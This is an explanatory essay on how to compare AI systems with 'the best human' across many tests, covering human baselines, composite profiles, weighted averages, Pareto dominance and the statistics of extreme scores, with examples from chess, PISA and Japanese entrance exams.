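# Comparing the best human and the best AI on many metrics at once

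## Scores, profiles and human baselines

Researchers often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by giving it a test that people also take and comparing the results. On one test, a system is better than the best human if it beats the highest human score. On ten or fifty tests, "better than the best human" becomes ambiguous, because different people usually hold the highest scores. This ambiguity matters in practice because companies, researchers and governments talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with broad human-level ability, and superintelligence, roughly an AI well beyond that level. Many definitions of both compare AI with people across a long list of abilities.

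### One scale

Chess players are easy to compare because every serious player has a rating, a single number that rises with good results and falls with bad ones. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points when they meet, with one point for a win and half for a draw. If the gap is d rating points, the stronger player's expected share is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is one half when the ratings are equal.

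Magnus Carlsen is narrowly the best human on the international chess federation's rating list for December 2026. Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*, a Bulgarian news story on the list, puts him first with 2804, ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura on 2792. With a 12-point lead, he would be expected to score about 51.7% of the points against either of them.

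The chess program Stockfish has a rating of around 3653, according to the technology site TechSpot, nearly 800 points above Carlsen's highest. Under the formula, the program's expected score against Carlsen at his present rating is more than 99% of the points. That figure should be treated with some caution because chess programs earn their ratings mostly against one another, and a rating means little outside the pool of players that produced it. But games against people also suggest that the best programs are much stronger than the best players. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a series of online blitz games, in which each side has only a few minutes, between Nakamura, then second in the world, and a program named LeelaKnightOdds. The program won the series 14–2 despite starting every game without one of its knights, a handicap that would normally decide a game between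 two grandmasters.

The claim that a chess program is stronger than the best human is clear and true. There is no need to specify which human, because the program is stronger than the top-ranked player, whoever that is, and therefore stronger than everyone else.

### A second scale

Identifying the best performer gets harder with more than one metric, meaning a test or scale on which a person or a machine gets a score. Chess has several metrics, since the same players also compete at faster speeds. In November 2026, 24 elite players met in Budapest for an event that combined blitz, the somewhat slower rapid game, and "Fast Classic", a faster form of the traditional long game. Alireza Firouzja, tenth in the world, won, and Anish Giri, eleventh, came second, according to ETV Bharat's *Total Chess World Championship Tour Pilot* (2026). Neither was in the top two of the classical list. Carlsen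 came 17th, but his place is poor evidence of his strength because he had declined to play three of his Fast Classic games.

Other sports show the same thing more clearly. Elite tennis players serve very fast, but the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time, as the 2014 essay *Why the tails come apart* notes. Height helps in basketball, but many thousands of American men are taller than the average professional and do not play in the professional league. Arnold Schwarzenegger, whom the later reply *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart* discusses at length, is a partial exception. He was a champion bodybuilder, a leading film actor, a state governor and a property millionaire, though he was the best in the world at one of these at most.

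School tests supply numbers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an international assessment of 15-year-olds named PISA. Four Chinese provinces and cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) enter it together as B-S-J-Z. These are mean scores from the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*:

| School system | Science | Mathematics | Reading |
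|---|---|---|---|
| B-S-J-Z (China) | 597 | 612 | 527 |
| Singapore | 560 | 563 | 535 |
| OECD average | 482 | 463 | 461 |

B-S-J-Z leads the world in science and mathematics, and Singapore leads in reading, so which school system is best depends on how much reading counts.

The split is sharper among individual students. Marilyn Achiron, writing on the OECD's education blog about an earlier round, reports that on average across OECD countries, 16.3% of students reached the top two proficiency levels in at least one of the three subjects, but only 4.1% did so in all three. Three quarters of the students who excelled in at least one subject therefore did not excel in all three, even though reaching the top two levels is far easier than being the best in the world.

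### Profiles, aggregate scores and baselines

Each row of the table is a profile, which is the list of scores that one person or one system (here, one school system) gets on all the metrics. An aggregate score is one number computed from a whole profile, such as a weighted average. Mint's *Alireza Firouzja wins Total Chess Budapest Pilot after Armageddon draw* explains the aggregate score used in Budapest. A blitz win earned one point, a rapid win four and a Fast Classic win eight, with half of that for a draw. On the last day of the match for third place, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave won the blitz 3.5 to 0.5. Caruana then won one rapid game and drew the other, and they drew the Fast Classic. With these weights, Caruana won the day 10.5 to 9.5. If every game had counted for one point, Vachier-Lagrave would have won it 4.5 to 2.5.

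A human baseline is the human score or scores with which researchers compare an AI system's results on a test. It can be a single number for a single test. A reference profile is the human profile that a definition or a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) uses as its standard. It needs a number for every metric, and someone has to decide which people those numbers come from.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose one way to make this comparison in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would give the AI system and a large sample of people the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. They call these ten percentages the system's cognitive profile.

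The human baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school. The stated reason is that real work draws on knowledge people acquire as adults and through schooling. This choice is reasonable, but it affects every number that follows. The same system would probably outperform a larger percentage of the sample if it included people who left school early, and a smaller percentage if it were restricted to university graduates.

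For this reason, guides to good practice ask researchers to describe the people as carefully as the machine. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) tells them to specify which human population serves as the reference, and warns that psychology has relied too heavily on educated participants from rich Western countries. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks developers to justify any human figure that is neither an average nor the same measure they report for the model. A developer who used the best human score as the baseline would normally have to explain why.

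### Reading a score

A score of 597 is hard to interpret without knowing how other people did. The simplest way to show this is with a percentile. The 90th percentile is the score that only 10% of the group exceeded, so a student with that score in a year of 1,000 has about 100 students ahead of her.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Calculating it means squaring each score's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If half a class scores 40 and the other half 60, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. A score of 70 on that test would be two standard deviations above average.

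Many human measurements, such as height, roughly follow the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which most people are near the average and few are far from it. About 68% of people are within one standard deviation of the average, about 2.3% are more than two above it, and about one in a thousand are more than three above it. PISA science results are one way to check how well this curve fits test scores. According to the OECD, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 258 points apart in the average member country. In a normal distribution that gap is 2.56 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 100 points. With an average of 482, a normal distribution would put 6.7% of students above 633, where the top two levels begin, and the actual share was 7.2%.

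That is a good fit, but a curve that fits the top 7% may not fit the top person in a million, and a comparison with the best human depends on that extreme.

Correlation measures how closely two metrics rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, one score determines the other exactly. At 0, people who score high on one metric have no general tendency to score high or low on the other. Suppose mathematics and reading scores both follow the normal curve and have a correlation of 0.5. Students who are two standard deviations above average in mathematics will then be, on average, one standard deviation above average in reading, so they will typically be good readers but not outstanding ones.

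Achiron's figures show a positive correlation between excelling in one subject and excelling in the others. Of the students, 16.3% excelled in at least one of the three subjects and 4.1% excelled in all three. If excellence in each subject were independent and equally common, only about 0.02% would have excelled in all three, so the actual share is about two hundred times higher. The correlation is still far too weak for the same students to top every subject.

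People who score well on one test of mental ability tend to score well on nearly all others. Psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, or *g*, which typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on a given test. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model places *g* above a set of broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and processing speed, each of which covers many narrow skills.

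Researchers still disagree about what the general factor is. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan argues that intelligence tests reflect the values and conditions of their time, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all. The correlations between test scores are better established, but they describe people and need not hold for machines. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which takes its list of abilities from the CHC model, found that the AI systems then available were strong in fields that depend on knowledge and critically weak at storing long-term memories. That combination would be very unusual in a healthy person. A high score on one test is therefore weaker evidence about a machine's other abilities than about a person's.

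### Whose scores?

The choice of human baseline matters outside test design because definitions of AGI depend on it, and some state it loosely. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions use "top human experts" or "all humans" as the baseline. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd asks which humans these definitions mean. He thinks that beating people picked at random is not very interesting, because employers hire specialists. But no specialist could match the specialists in every field at once.

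The definition of AGI can also matter legally. Some government strategies and policies already refer to AGI, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that varying definitions could change how those policies apply. Pei Wang, another researcher in the field, called a regulation that fits every definition "simply impossible". The definition chosen could determine which systems a law covers and who is responsible for what they do.

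Even "better than the typical person" is ambiguous when there are many metrics. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median, the score that half of the people exceed, on all ten of their faculties. On each faculty, the system beats at least half of the sample, but not the same half each time. If scores on the ten faculties followed the normal curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. A system slightly better than average at everything would therefore already have a profile that most people lack. The share of people who reach the threshold on every faculty falls towards zero as the threshold rises from the median to the 99th percentile, and then to the highest score in the sample. A claim that an AI has passed "the best human" could therefore refer to the scores of one real person or to the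 separate records of many.

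## Three meanings of "the best human"

Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Chi, take the same three tests as an AI system. The last row of the table shows the best human score from each column, so it is not any one person's set of scores.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 60 | 55 | 70.0 |
| Ben | 60 | 95 | 50 | 68.3 |
| Chi | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75.0 |
| AI | 85 | 85 | 60 | 76.7 |
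| Composite human | 95 | 95 | 75 | 88.3 |

The AI has a higher average than any of the three people, but it doesn't come first on any test. Whether it has beaten "the best human" depends on which of three meanings we give that phrase.

### One person, a composite, or everyone in turn

The best all-rounder is the real person with the highest aggregate score. The usual aggregate is a weighted average, found by multiplying each score by a weight of zero or more and adding the results, with the weights summing to 1. Who the best all-rounder is depends on the weights chosen. With equal weights it is Chi, and the AI is 1.7 points ahead. If Test 1 counts double, Ana rises to 76.25 and overtakes Chi, who stays at 75, while the AI rises to 78.75.

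The composite human is a made-up profile that combines the best human score on each metric. In this example, those scores are Ana's 95, Ben's 95 and Chi's 75. The composite beats the AI on every test, by an average of 11.7 points.

Mathematicians who study decisions with conflicting goals use the same construction. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a paper on such decisions at a food-delivery company, defines the "ideal point" as the list of the best values available for each goal taken alone. Usually no available option reaches it. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who wants a trip to be fast, cheap and convenient and probably cannot have all three.

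People similarly cannot match the composite human, but machines might. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that people cannot transfer their abilities to one another to form a "union function of all human capabilities", while an AI could, at least in theory. This is a reason to take the composite seriously as a target for AI, even though it would be an unreasonable standard for hiring people.

The third meaning is every real person, taken one at a time. The AI is compared separately with Ana, Ben and Chi, which requires a rule for what counts as winning. If the higher average wins, beating everyone is the same as beating the best all-rounder. If winning more tests is what counts, the AI beats each person by two tests to one, even though it doesn't come first on any test. It beats Ana on Tests 2 and 3, Ben on Tests 1 and 3, and Chi on Tests 1 and 2.

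A much stricter rule is that the AI must never lose. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, requires a superhuman AGI to outperform a human player in some games and never be outperformed by that player. This is close to the standard definition of dominance in mathematics, where one profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. By this rule, the AI beats none of the three people, because each of them outscores it on at least one metric.

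### Why beating everyone on everything means beating the composite

Under the strict rule, the composite human and "every real person" turn out to set the same standard. The following three statements are equivalent:

- (A) The AI matches or beats every person on every metric.
- (B) The AI matches or beats the composite human on every metric.
- (C) The AI has the highest weighted average, ties allowed, under every possible choice of non-negative weights.

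The proof takes four short steps.

1. A implies B. Every score in the composite profile is some real person's score. An AI that matches or beats everyone on Test 1 therefore matches or beats Ana's 95, and the same goes for the other tests.
2. B implies A. No person scores above the composite on any metric, so an AI that reaches the composite's score has reached everyone's.
3. A implies C. If the AI scores at least as high as Ana on each test, multiplying both scores by the same non-negative weight keeps the AI level or ahead, and so does adding up the results. The same holds for Ben and Chi.
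4. C implies A. "Every possible choice of weights" includes putting all the weight on one test. The weighted average is then just the score on that test, so the AI must be top, or tied for top, on Test 1. Moving all the weight to Test 2 and then to Test 3 gives the same result there.

*Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012), a study of the indices that rank countries by development, proves the link between A and C for any two profiles. It also shows that stretching or squeezing a test's scale cannot change a verdict of this kind, as long as higher scores stay higher. The same rescaling can change who leads on average.

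The words "matches or beats" matter because an AI with exactly the composite's profile would tie with the composite, not dominate it. The same AI would dominate Ana, Ben and Chi, since each of them falls short of the composite on at least one metric.

Nor does it help the human side to combine people by averaging their scores. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model from Google DeepMind, call an AI "supercompetent" if it exceeds the best human score in every productive skill, which is the composite standard without ties. They call it "superintelligent" if it dominates every mix of people, counting the ability to work with others as one more metric. A mix's score on each metric is the average of its members' scores. Since an average is never higher than the highest score in it, an AI that matches the composite on all the metrics also matches every mix. (What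 a team can produce together is another matter.)

The equivalence holds only when the comparison covers every possible set of weights. It fails for one fixed set, as the table shows, because the AI's average is above every person's but still far below the composite's. *Human ≠ AGI* allows for the same gap, arguing that a single AI with all existing machine abilities would on average outperform any person, but perhaps not humanity taken as a single agent.

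### A ladder of claims

Statement C is the strongest of several claims that a headline such as "AI beats the best humans" might mean. They are listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What the headline then means | Is it true of the example AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No person beats the AI on every metric | Nobody is better than the AI at everything | Yes |
| 2. The AI is best under some weights | There is a way of counting the tests that puts the AI first | Yes |
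| 3. The AI is best under stated weights | The AI beats the best all-rounder, given those weights | Yes, with equal weights |
| 4. The AI is best under every weighting in a limited range | People who disagree a little about the weights still agree that the AI wins | Yes if every test must count for at least 30%, no if the minimum is 25% |
| 5. The AI is best under all weights | Nobody is better than the AI at anything on the list | No |

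Each claim implies the ones above it, as long as the range in claim 4 includes the weights in claim 3. Only the step from claim 2 to claim 1 needs an argument. If somebody beat the AI on every metric, that person would have a higher weighted average under any weights, so no weights would make the AI best.

The first two claims are easy to satisfy because one outstanding ability is enough. A pocket calculator can't write essays, but nobody beats it at arithmetic, so nobody beats it at everything, and it comes first if only arithmetic counts. The first claim does exclude some systems with no outstanding ability, such as an AI exactly at the human median on every ability, since some people are above the median on all of them.

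An AI can also satisfy the first claim and fail the second. Suppose a second AI scores 76, 76 and 52. Nobody beats it on everything, because it is ahead of Ana on Test 2, Ben on Test 1 and Chi on both. But the average of Ana's and Ben's profiles is 77.5, 77.5 and 52.5, which is higher than the second AI's score on every test, so its weighted average is higher under any weights. At least one of Ana and Ben must do as well as their average, so one of them is ahead of the second AI whatever the weights. Mathematicians call such a profile "unsupported", and Ceyhan notes that a search using weighted sums will generally miss it.

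The same reasoning applies to what Imas and colleagues call "minimal AGI", which they formally define as an AI whose profile some mix of people could equal. Whatever the weights, a mix cannot have a higher weighted average than its best member, so a minimal AGI can tie with the best all-rounder but never beat them.

Claim 3 is the one people most often have evidence for, but its weakness is that the result may depend mainly on the choice of weights. *Human ≠ AGI* offers an extreme case. It argues that if intelligence means average performance across all possible problems, then the AI of 2020 was already smarter than any human, because one person can learn only a small subset of domains. Few people would have accepted that conclusion in 2020, and the obvious premise to question is that intelligence should be measured by that average.

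Claim 4 is a way to check how much the weights matter. In the example, the AI falls behind Chi when Test 3 counts for more than 40%. If every test must count for at least 30%, Test 3 can count for at most 40%, and the worst the AI can do is tie with Chi at 75. If the minimum is 25%, a critic can choose weights of 25%, 25% and 50%, and Chi wins by 75 to 72.5. Seth and McGillivray test development rankings this way, starting from an agreed minimum and maximum weight for each component.

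Foster and colleagues turn the idea into a single number. Let A be the leader's margin under the stated weights, and let B be the largest margin by which the rival could win under any weights. The robustness of the lead is A/(A + B), or 100% if the rival can never win. The AI leads Chi by 1.67 points with equal weights, and Chi could win by 15 if only Test 3 counted, so the robustness is 1.67/16.67, or 10%. A critic would therefore have to reassign more than 10% of the total weight to reverse the result. The AI's leads over Ana and Ben are much more robust, at 40% and 45%.

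Their real data show that two equal leads can differ greatly in robustness. They used the 2004 figures for the United Nations' Human Development Index, which then gave equal weight to health, education and standard of living. Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three components, so its lead was 100% robust. Ireland was behind Canada on health, and its lead was only 14.3% robust.

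### A headline from Tokyo

In April 2026 the Tokyo company LifePrompt announced that ChatGPT had come top in the entrance exams of two leading Japanese universities (Kyodo News, *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*). The company gave the model the questions as images, and teachers from a large cram school marked the essays. On the University of Tokyo's science papers ChatGPT scored 503 out of 550, against 453 for the highest-scoring successful applicant to the medical track. On the humanities papers it scored 452, against 434. It also beat the top scorers in law and medicine at Kyoto University.

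This is claim 3. ChatGPT beat that year's best all-rounder when each subject was weighted by the marks the university allots to it. The result is more impressive than most of its kind because no AI company chose the weights to suit its product.

The weaker claims hold almost automatically. ChatGPT got full marks in mathematics on the science papers (Asia News Network, *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score*, 2026), so no applicant could have beaten it on mathematics alone.

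The stronger claims have less support. ChatGPT scored 90% in English but only 25% on essay-style questions in subjects such as World History. Its humanities lead was 18 points out of 550, and a marking scheme that gave more weight to those essays could well have erased it. To support claim 5, LifePrompt would have needed the best applicant's score in every subject, but both reports compare only totals. It seems very likely that someone admitted to the University of Tokyo scored above 25% on the history essays. The headline could mean either that ChatGPT beat the top applicant, which is well supported, or that it beat the best applicants at everything, which is almost certainly false.

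Satoshi Kurihara, a professor at Keio University, told Kyodo that people and AI should not compete on the same playing field, and compared the result to a calculator's speed at sums. That comparison understates the result, because a calculator meets claim 2 at most, while ChatGPT won on a total that the examiners had designed for people.

### The people whom nobody dominates

One way to avoid choosing a single "best human" is to keep everyone on the Pareto frontier, the set of people whom nobody dominates. Ana, Ben and Chi are all on it, because each outscores the other two on at least one test. If a fourth person, Dev, scored 70 on every test, he would not be on it, because Chi would dominate him.

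Comparing an AI with the whole frontier includes a comparison with the best all-rounder, without anyone having to choose weights for the tests. Whatever the weights, as long as every test gets some, the best all-rounder is on the frontier, because anyone who dominated that person would have a higher weighted average. The comparison also requires no common scale for the tests.

The drawback is that the comparison often gives no verdict. On these tests, the AI wins if it dominates everyone on the frontier and loses if anyone on the frontier dominates it. In the example neither happens, and the AI joins Ana, Ben and Chi on the frontier. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation (2022)* proposes AI leaderboards that work this way. All systems on the frontier share first place, those on the next frontier among the remaining systems share second place, and so on. In its illustration with nine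 invented systems, five tie for first.

As metrics are added, it becomes rarer for one person to dominate another, meaning to beat them on every metric. Suppose the scores on different tests are independent of one another. One person then has a 1 in 2 chance of beating another on one test, 1 in 4 on both of two tests, and about 1 in a million on all of 20. Among 1,000 people there are 999,000 ways to pick a winner and a loser, so with 20 tests we should expect only about one case of dominance, and nearly everyone is on the frontier. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) proves that, for n people, dominance almost disappears once the number of independent metrics passes about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of n. For eight billion people that is about 66 metrics.

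The essay *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* encourages people in their careers by pointing out that reaching the frontier on a combination of skills is far easier than being the best at one. For the same reason, an AI's place on the frontier of a long list of tests may mean very little.

Real scores are not independent, which makes dominance more common. With three independent metrics, one of any two profiles would dominate the other only 25% of the time. In the development data of Foster and colleagues, one country dominated the other in 69.7% of all pairs among 177 countries, presumably because rich countries also tend to be healthy and well educated. But among the ten highest-ranked countries, this was true of only 4 of 45 pairs, or 9%. Dominance separates strong profiles from weak ones fairly well, but it is much less useful for comparing strong profiles with each other, which a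 search for the best human requires.

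## Why no one person holds the best score on every metric

The gap between the best real person and a composite human with the best score on every metric depends mainly on how many people took the tests and how strongly scores on different tests correlate. The number of people matters even with only one test.

### The best of N people

Suppose N people picked at random take a test on which scores follow the normal curve. Their best score is below some level x only if all N of them score below x. If a share F of the population scores below x, the chance of this is F^N, which shrinks as N grows. Larger groups therefore tend to have higher best scores. All figures in this table are in standard deviations (SDs) of the population's scores:

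| People tested | Expected best score above the population average | Variation in the best score between groups | Variation in the average score between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

The third column comes from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a journal article on extreme values. The article also has a separate formula for the expected best score, and its results match the second column to within 0.01.

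The expected best score keeps rising slowly as more people are tested. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the expected best of ten billion people at about 6.45 SDs above the average. On the usual IQ scale, with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, the best of 100 people would score about 138 and the best of ten billion about 197. A "human maximum" therefore means little without the number of people tested. An AI that scores 3 SDs above the human average has an 87% chance of beating the best of 100 people, a 26% chance of beating the best of 1,000, and almost no chance of beating the best of 10,000.

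The best score also varies more from group to group than the average does, because it depends on a single person. In groups of 100 people, the best score falls between 1.9 and 3.3 SDs above the mean nine times in ten, and it varies about four times as much as the average. In groups of a million, it varies about 250 times as much.

The human maximum on a metric can depend heavily on one person. Without Jeanne Calment, who lived for 122 years and 164 days, the longest human lifespan on record would be more than three years shorter. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* simulated the longest lives among ten billion people with a standard model of mortality, and a lead as large as hers appeared in only about 0.02% of the runs. The record may be wrong, she may have been extraordinarily lucky, or the model may fit ordinary lifespans well but the longest ones badly.

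A test with a ceiling hides this instability. Suppose everyone more than 2 SDs above average, or 2.3% of people, gets full marks. The best of 100 people will then have full marks 90% of the time, and the best of 1,000 practically always. The human maximum looks stable only because the test can't separate someone at 2 SDs from someone at 5. An AI with full marks ties with both. One remedy is a harder test. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) studied people whose SAT scores in early adolescence put them in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. American colleges use the SAT for admissions, and it leaves far more room at the top than a test written for young adolescents.

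### The same person on two metrics

If two people take two tests whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, the one who does better on the first also does better on the second two-thirds of the time. In larger groups, the same person rarely comes first on both. In simulations from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, with a correlation of about 0.25, the same person topped both tests 58% of the time in groups of two and 11% in groups of twenty. For a 50% chance that one person tops both tests, the correlation has to be about 0.78 in a group of ten and 0.91 in a group of a hundred.

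For normal scores, the chance that one person tops both tests falls towards zero as N grows, for any correlation below 1, but more slowly than the essay suggests. The essay claims it eventually approaches 1 in N, the figure for unrelated tests. Its own 11% for twenty people is already more than double the 5% that unrelated tests would give, and that ratio keeps growing with N. With a correlation of 0.5 and a million people, the chance is roughly 1 in 300.

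The two abilities can be closely related even when different people score highest on each. According to the essay, even two tests with a correlation of 0.9999 will have different winners if the group is large enough. The winner on one test will usually be very good on the other, but not the best.

### Ten metrics and a million people

With more metrics, the more useful question is how far the best all-rounder falls short of the composite. A simple model gives an exact answer. Suppose there are d metrics and every pair of them has the same correlation r. Each person has a general ability G, which helps on every metric, and a separate specific ability S for each metric. All of these are independent and follow the normal curve with an average of 0 and an SD of 1. The person's score on metric i is

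√r × G + √(1 − r) × Sᵢ

1. The variance, which is the square of the SD, is r + (1 − r) = 1 for each score. Two scores have only the G part in common, so their correlation is r.
2. Now average one person's d scores. The general part is the same in each, so it stays at √r × G. The specific parts partly cancel, and their variance shrinks from 1 − r to (1 − r)/d. The average therefore has an SD of √(r + (1 − r)/d).
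3. Let E be the expected best of N people on one metric, as in the table above. The best average among the same N people is expected to be E × √(r + (1 − r)/d).
4. The composite human takes the best of N scores on every metric, so its expected score is E on each of them and its average is E too.

The best all-rounder's expected average is therefore the composite's multiplied by √(r + (1 − r)/d). The number of people drops out. Some values of this multiplier:

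| Number of metrics | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

As the number of metrics grows, the multiplier approaches √r, so beyond about ten metrics the correlation matters much more than the number of metrics. The multiplier applies to distances above the human average, so a value of 0.74 means that the best all-rounder is 74% as far above that average as the composite, not that they get 74% of its marks.

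Among a million people scored on ten metrics with a correlation of 0.5, the composite of the best scores is about 4.86 SDs above the mean on every metric (an IQ of 173), while the best all-rounder averages about 3.6 (an IQ of 154). A person who averaged 4.86 would be 6.56 SDs above the mean on the distribution of averages, which is about one person in 36 billion. The essay on expected maxima gives the number of humans who have ever lived as 100 to 120 billion, so about three people in all of history would reach that average. Reaching 4.86 on each of the ten metrics is far rarer, at about one person in 46 trillion.

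The best all-rounder scores unevenly across the metrics. In this model, the differences between a person's scores don't depend on the person's average, so the best all-rounder's ten scores will typically run from about 2.5 to about 4.7. Roughly 6,000 of the million people would do better on the all-rounder's weakest metric. Even the all-rounder's strongest score is usually a little short of the record, so the best all-rounder may well hold no records. Most record-holders have averages too low to contend for best all-rounder. Someone who holds one record at 4.86 will average about 2.4 on the other nine metrics and 2.7 overall.

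### One person in eleven

The same model explains why only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten metrics when the correlation is 0.5. At r = 0.5 the general and specific parts have equal weight, so a score is above the median when G + Sᵢ > 0, which means G > −Sᵢ. To be above the median on all d metrics, a person needs G to be larger than all of −S₁, …, −S_d. These and G are d + 1 independent draws from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that G is the largest is therefore 1/(d + 1), which is 1/11 for ten metrics.

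Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex of a simplex*, use a general formula for the chance that a person is above the median on all d metrics when every pair of metrics has correlation r. The formula gives 1/(d + 1) when r is 0.5. They prove that for large d the chance shrinks roughly in proportion to d^(1 − 1/r). Doubling a large number of metrics therefore cuts the share of people who are above the median on all of them to about half at r = 0.5 and about a fifth at r = 0.3.

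*The number of exceptional people* (Gignac, 2025) reports a similar calculation for higher thresholds. Gignac simulated 20 million people with three traits that matter to employers: intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. In earlier research, the last two correlated at 0.42, and intelligence was almost unrelated to either. About 16% of the simulated people were above average on all three traits, 0.94% were at least 1 SD above, and 85 in a million were at least 2 SDs above. Only one of the 20 million was 3 SDs above average on all three.

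### How far to trust the model

The one-in-eleven result is fairly reliable because it concerns the middle of the distribution, where the normal curve tends to fit well. The results for a million people depend on the far tail, where there is little data to check the curve against. They are also very sensitive to the correlation. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the frequency of people who average 4.86 from one in 36 billion to one in 1.7 billion, so a few of them would be alive today.

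The gap between the composite of record scores and the best individual average could be larger or smaller than the normal curve implies, depending on what produces extreme scores. If they come mostly from rare specific talents, the records will be higher but the best averages will barely change, so the gap will grow. If they come mostly from rare general talent, the same few people will hold many of the records and the gap will shrink.

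Test ceilings also shrink the gap between the best individual and a composite of the best human scores. If anyone more than 2 SDs above the mean on a test gets full marks, the composite has full marks on all ten tests, and nearly 60 people in the million would match it. Easy tests can therefore make it look as if one person can be the best at everything.

The model also assumes that the same million people take every test. In practice, each field has its own pool of people who have seriously tried it, and these pools differ in size. Correlations also vary from pair to pair, but the multiplier is the same if r is the average over all pairs.

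### How closely human abilities go together

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable starting point for mental abilities. *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* (Bryan and Mayer, 2020) combined 60 articles on abilities such as quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning and verbal knowledge. The average correlation was between 0.52 and 0.66, depending on the statistical model. For ten metrics, the multiplier is then between 0.75 and 0.83.

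Physical abilities can correlate just as strongly. In *The Influence of the ACTN3 R577X Genotype on Performance*, a pilot study of Brazilian decathletes, results in the 100 metres correlated with results in the 400 metres (0.76), the long jump (0.73) and the shot put (0.38).

These averages cover whole populations or samples, but the search for the best human concerns the people at the top. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1927 that mental abilities correlate less among people of high ability, an idea now known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Most of the evidence supports him. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017) analysed 408 studies published over a century and found that the average correlation between tests falls as ability rises. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review covering 264,300 people, mostly found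 the same. So did *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age*, which reanalysed the individual scores of 42,207 German children and adolescents.

*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study that split 10,535 Irish schoolchildren into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test. A single common factor accounted for 43.6% of the variation in seven other tests among the low scorers, and 36.2% among the high scorers. If all pairs of tests were equally related, the correlations would be about 0.34 and 0.26. For ten metrics, the effect would lower the multiplier from 0.64 to 0.57, which is noticeable but not dramatic.

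Some researchers suspect that the effect comes partly from the tests. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, object that the supporting studies tended to compare people of very low ability with everyone else, using tests that distinguish poorly between high scorers. This is the ceiling problem again, because the best people's marks can't correlate strongly if they are all similar. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, show by simulation that illness, low motivation or confusion about the test's language could produce the same pattern, since a person who is ill on the day does badly on every test.

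These objections weaken the case but don't overturn it. A more serious limitation is that "high ability" in much of this research means something like the top half of a school year. Nobody has good estimates of the correlations among the best few people in a million, so 0.5 is a guess for that group and probably too high.

### Time and specialism

Another reason to think it generous is that excellence takes practice. An athlete who trains 30 hours a week for ten events has three hours for each, though some training will help with several events. A specialist can spend all 30 on one.

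Measuring this trade-off is difficult because better athletes tend to be better at everything. *Performance trade-offs and individual quality* traces this observation to a study of swimming cod, which proposed that some cod are good athletes and others bad ones. *Performance constraints in decathletes* corrected for general quality in world-class athletes and found trade-offs both between particular abilities and between specialists and generalists. *Determinants of success in the Olympic decathlon* (2005), a reply to that paper, describes the earlier paper's evidence as a negative correlation, among 600 world-ranked decathletes, between an athlete's performance in his best event and his overall performance.

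Negative correlations between decathlon events can arise even if training for one event doesn't hurt performance in another. Anyone who is weak in one event must be strong in others to be world-ranked, so selecting athletes by their totals creates some negative correlations. Correcting for general quality can have the same effect. If each athlete's ten results are expressed as differences from his own average, they sum to zero, so results above his average must be offset by results below it.

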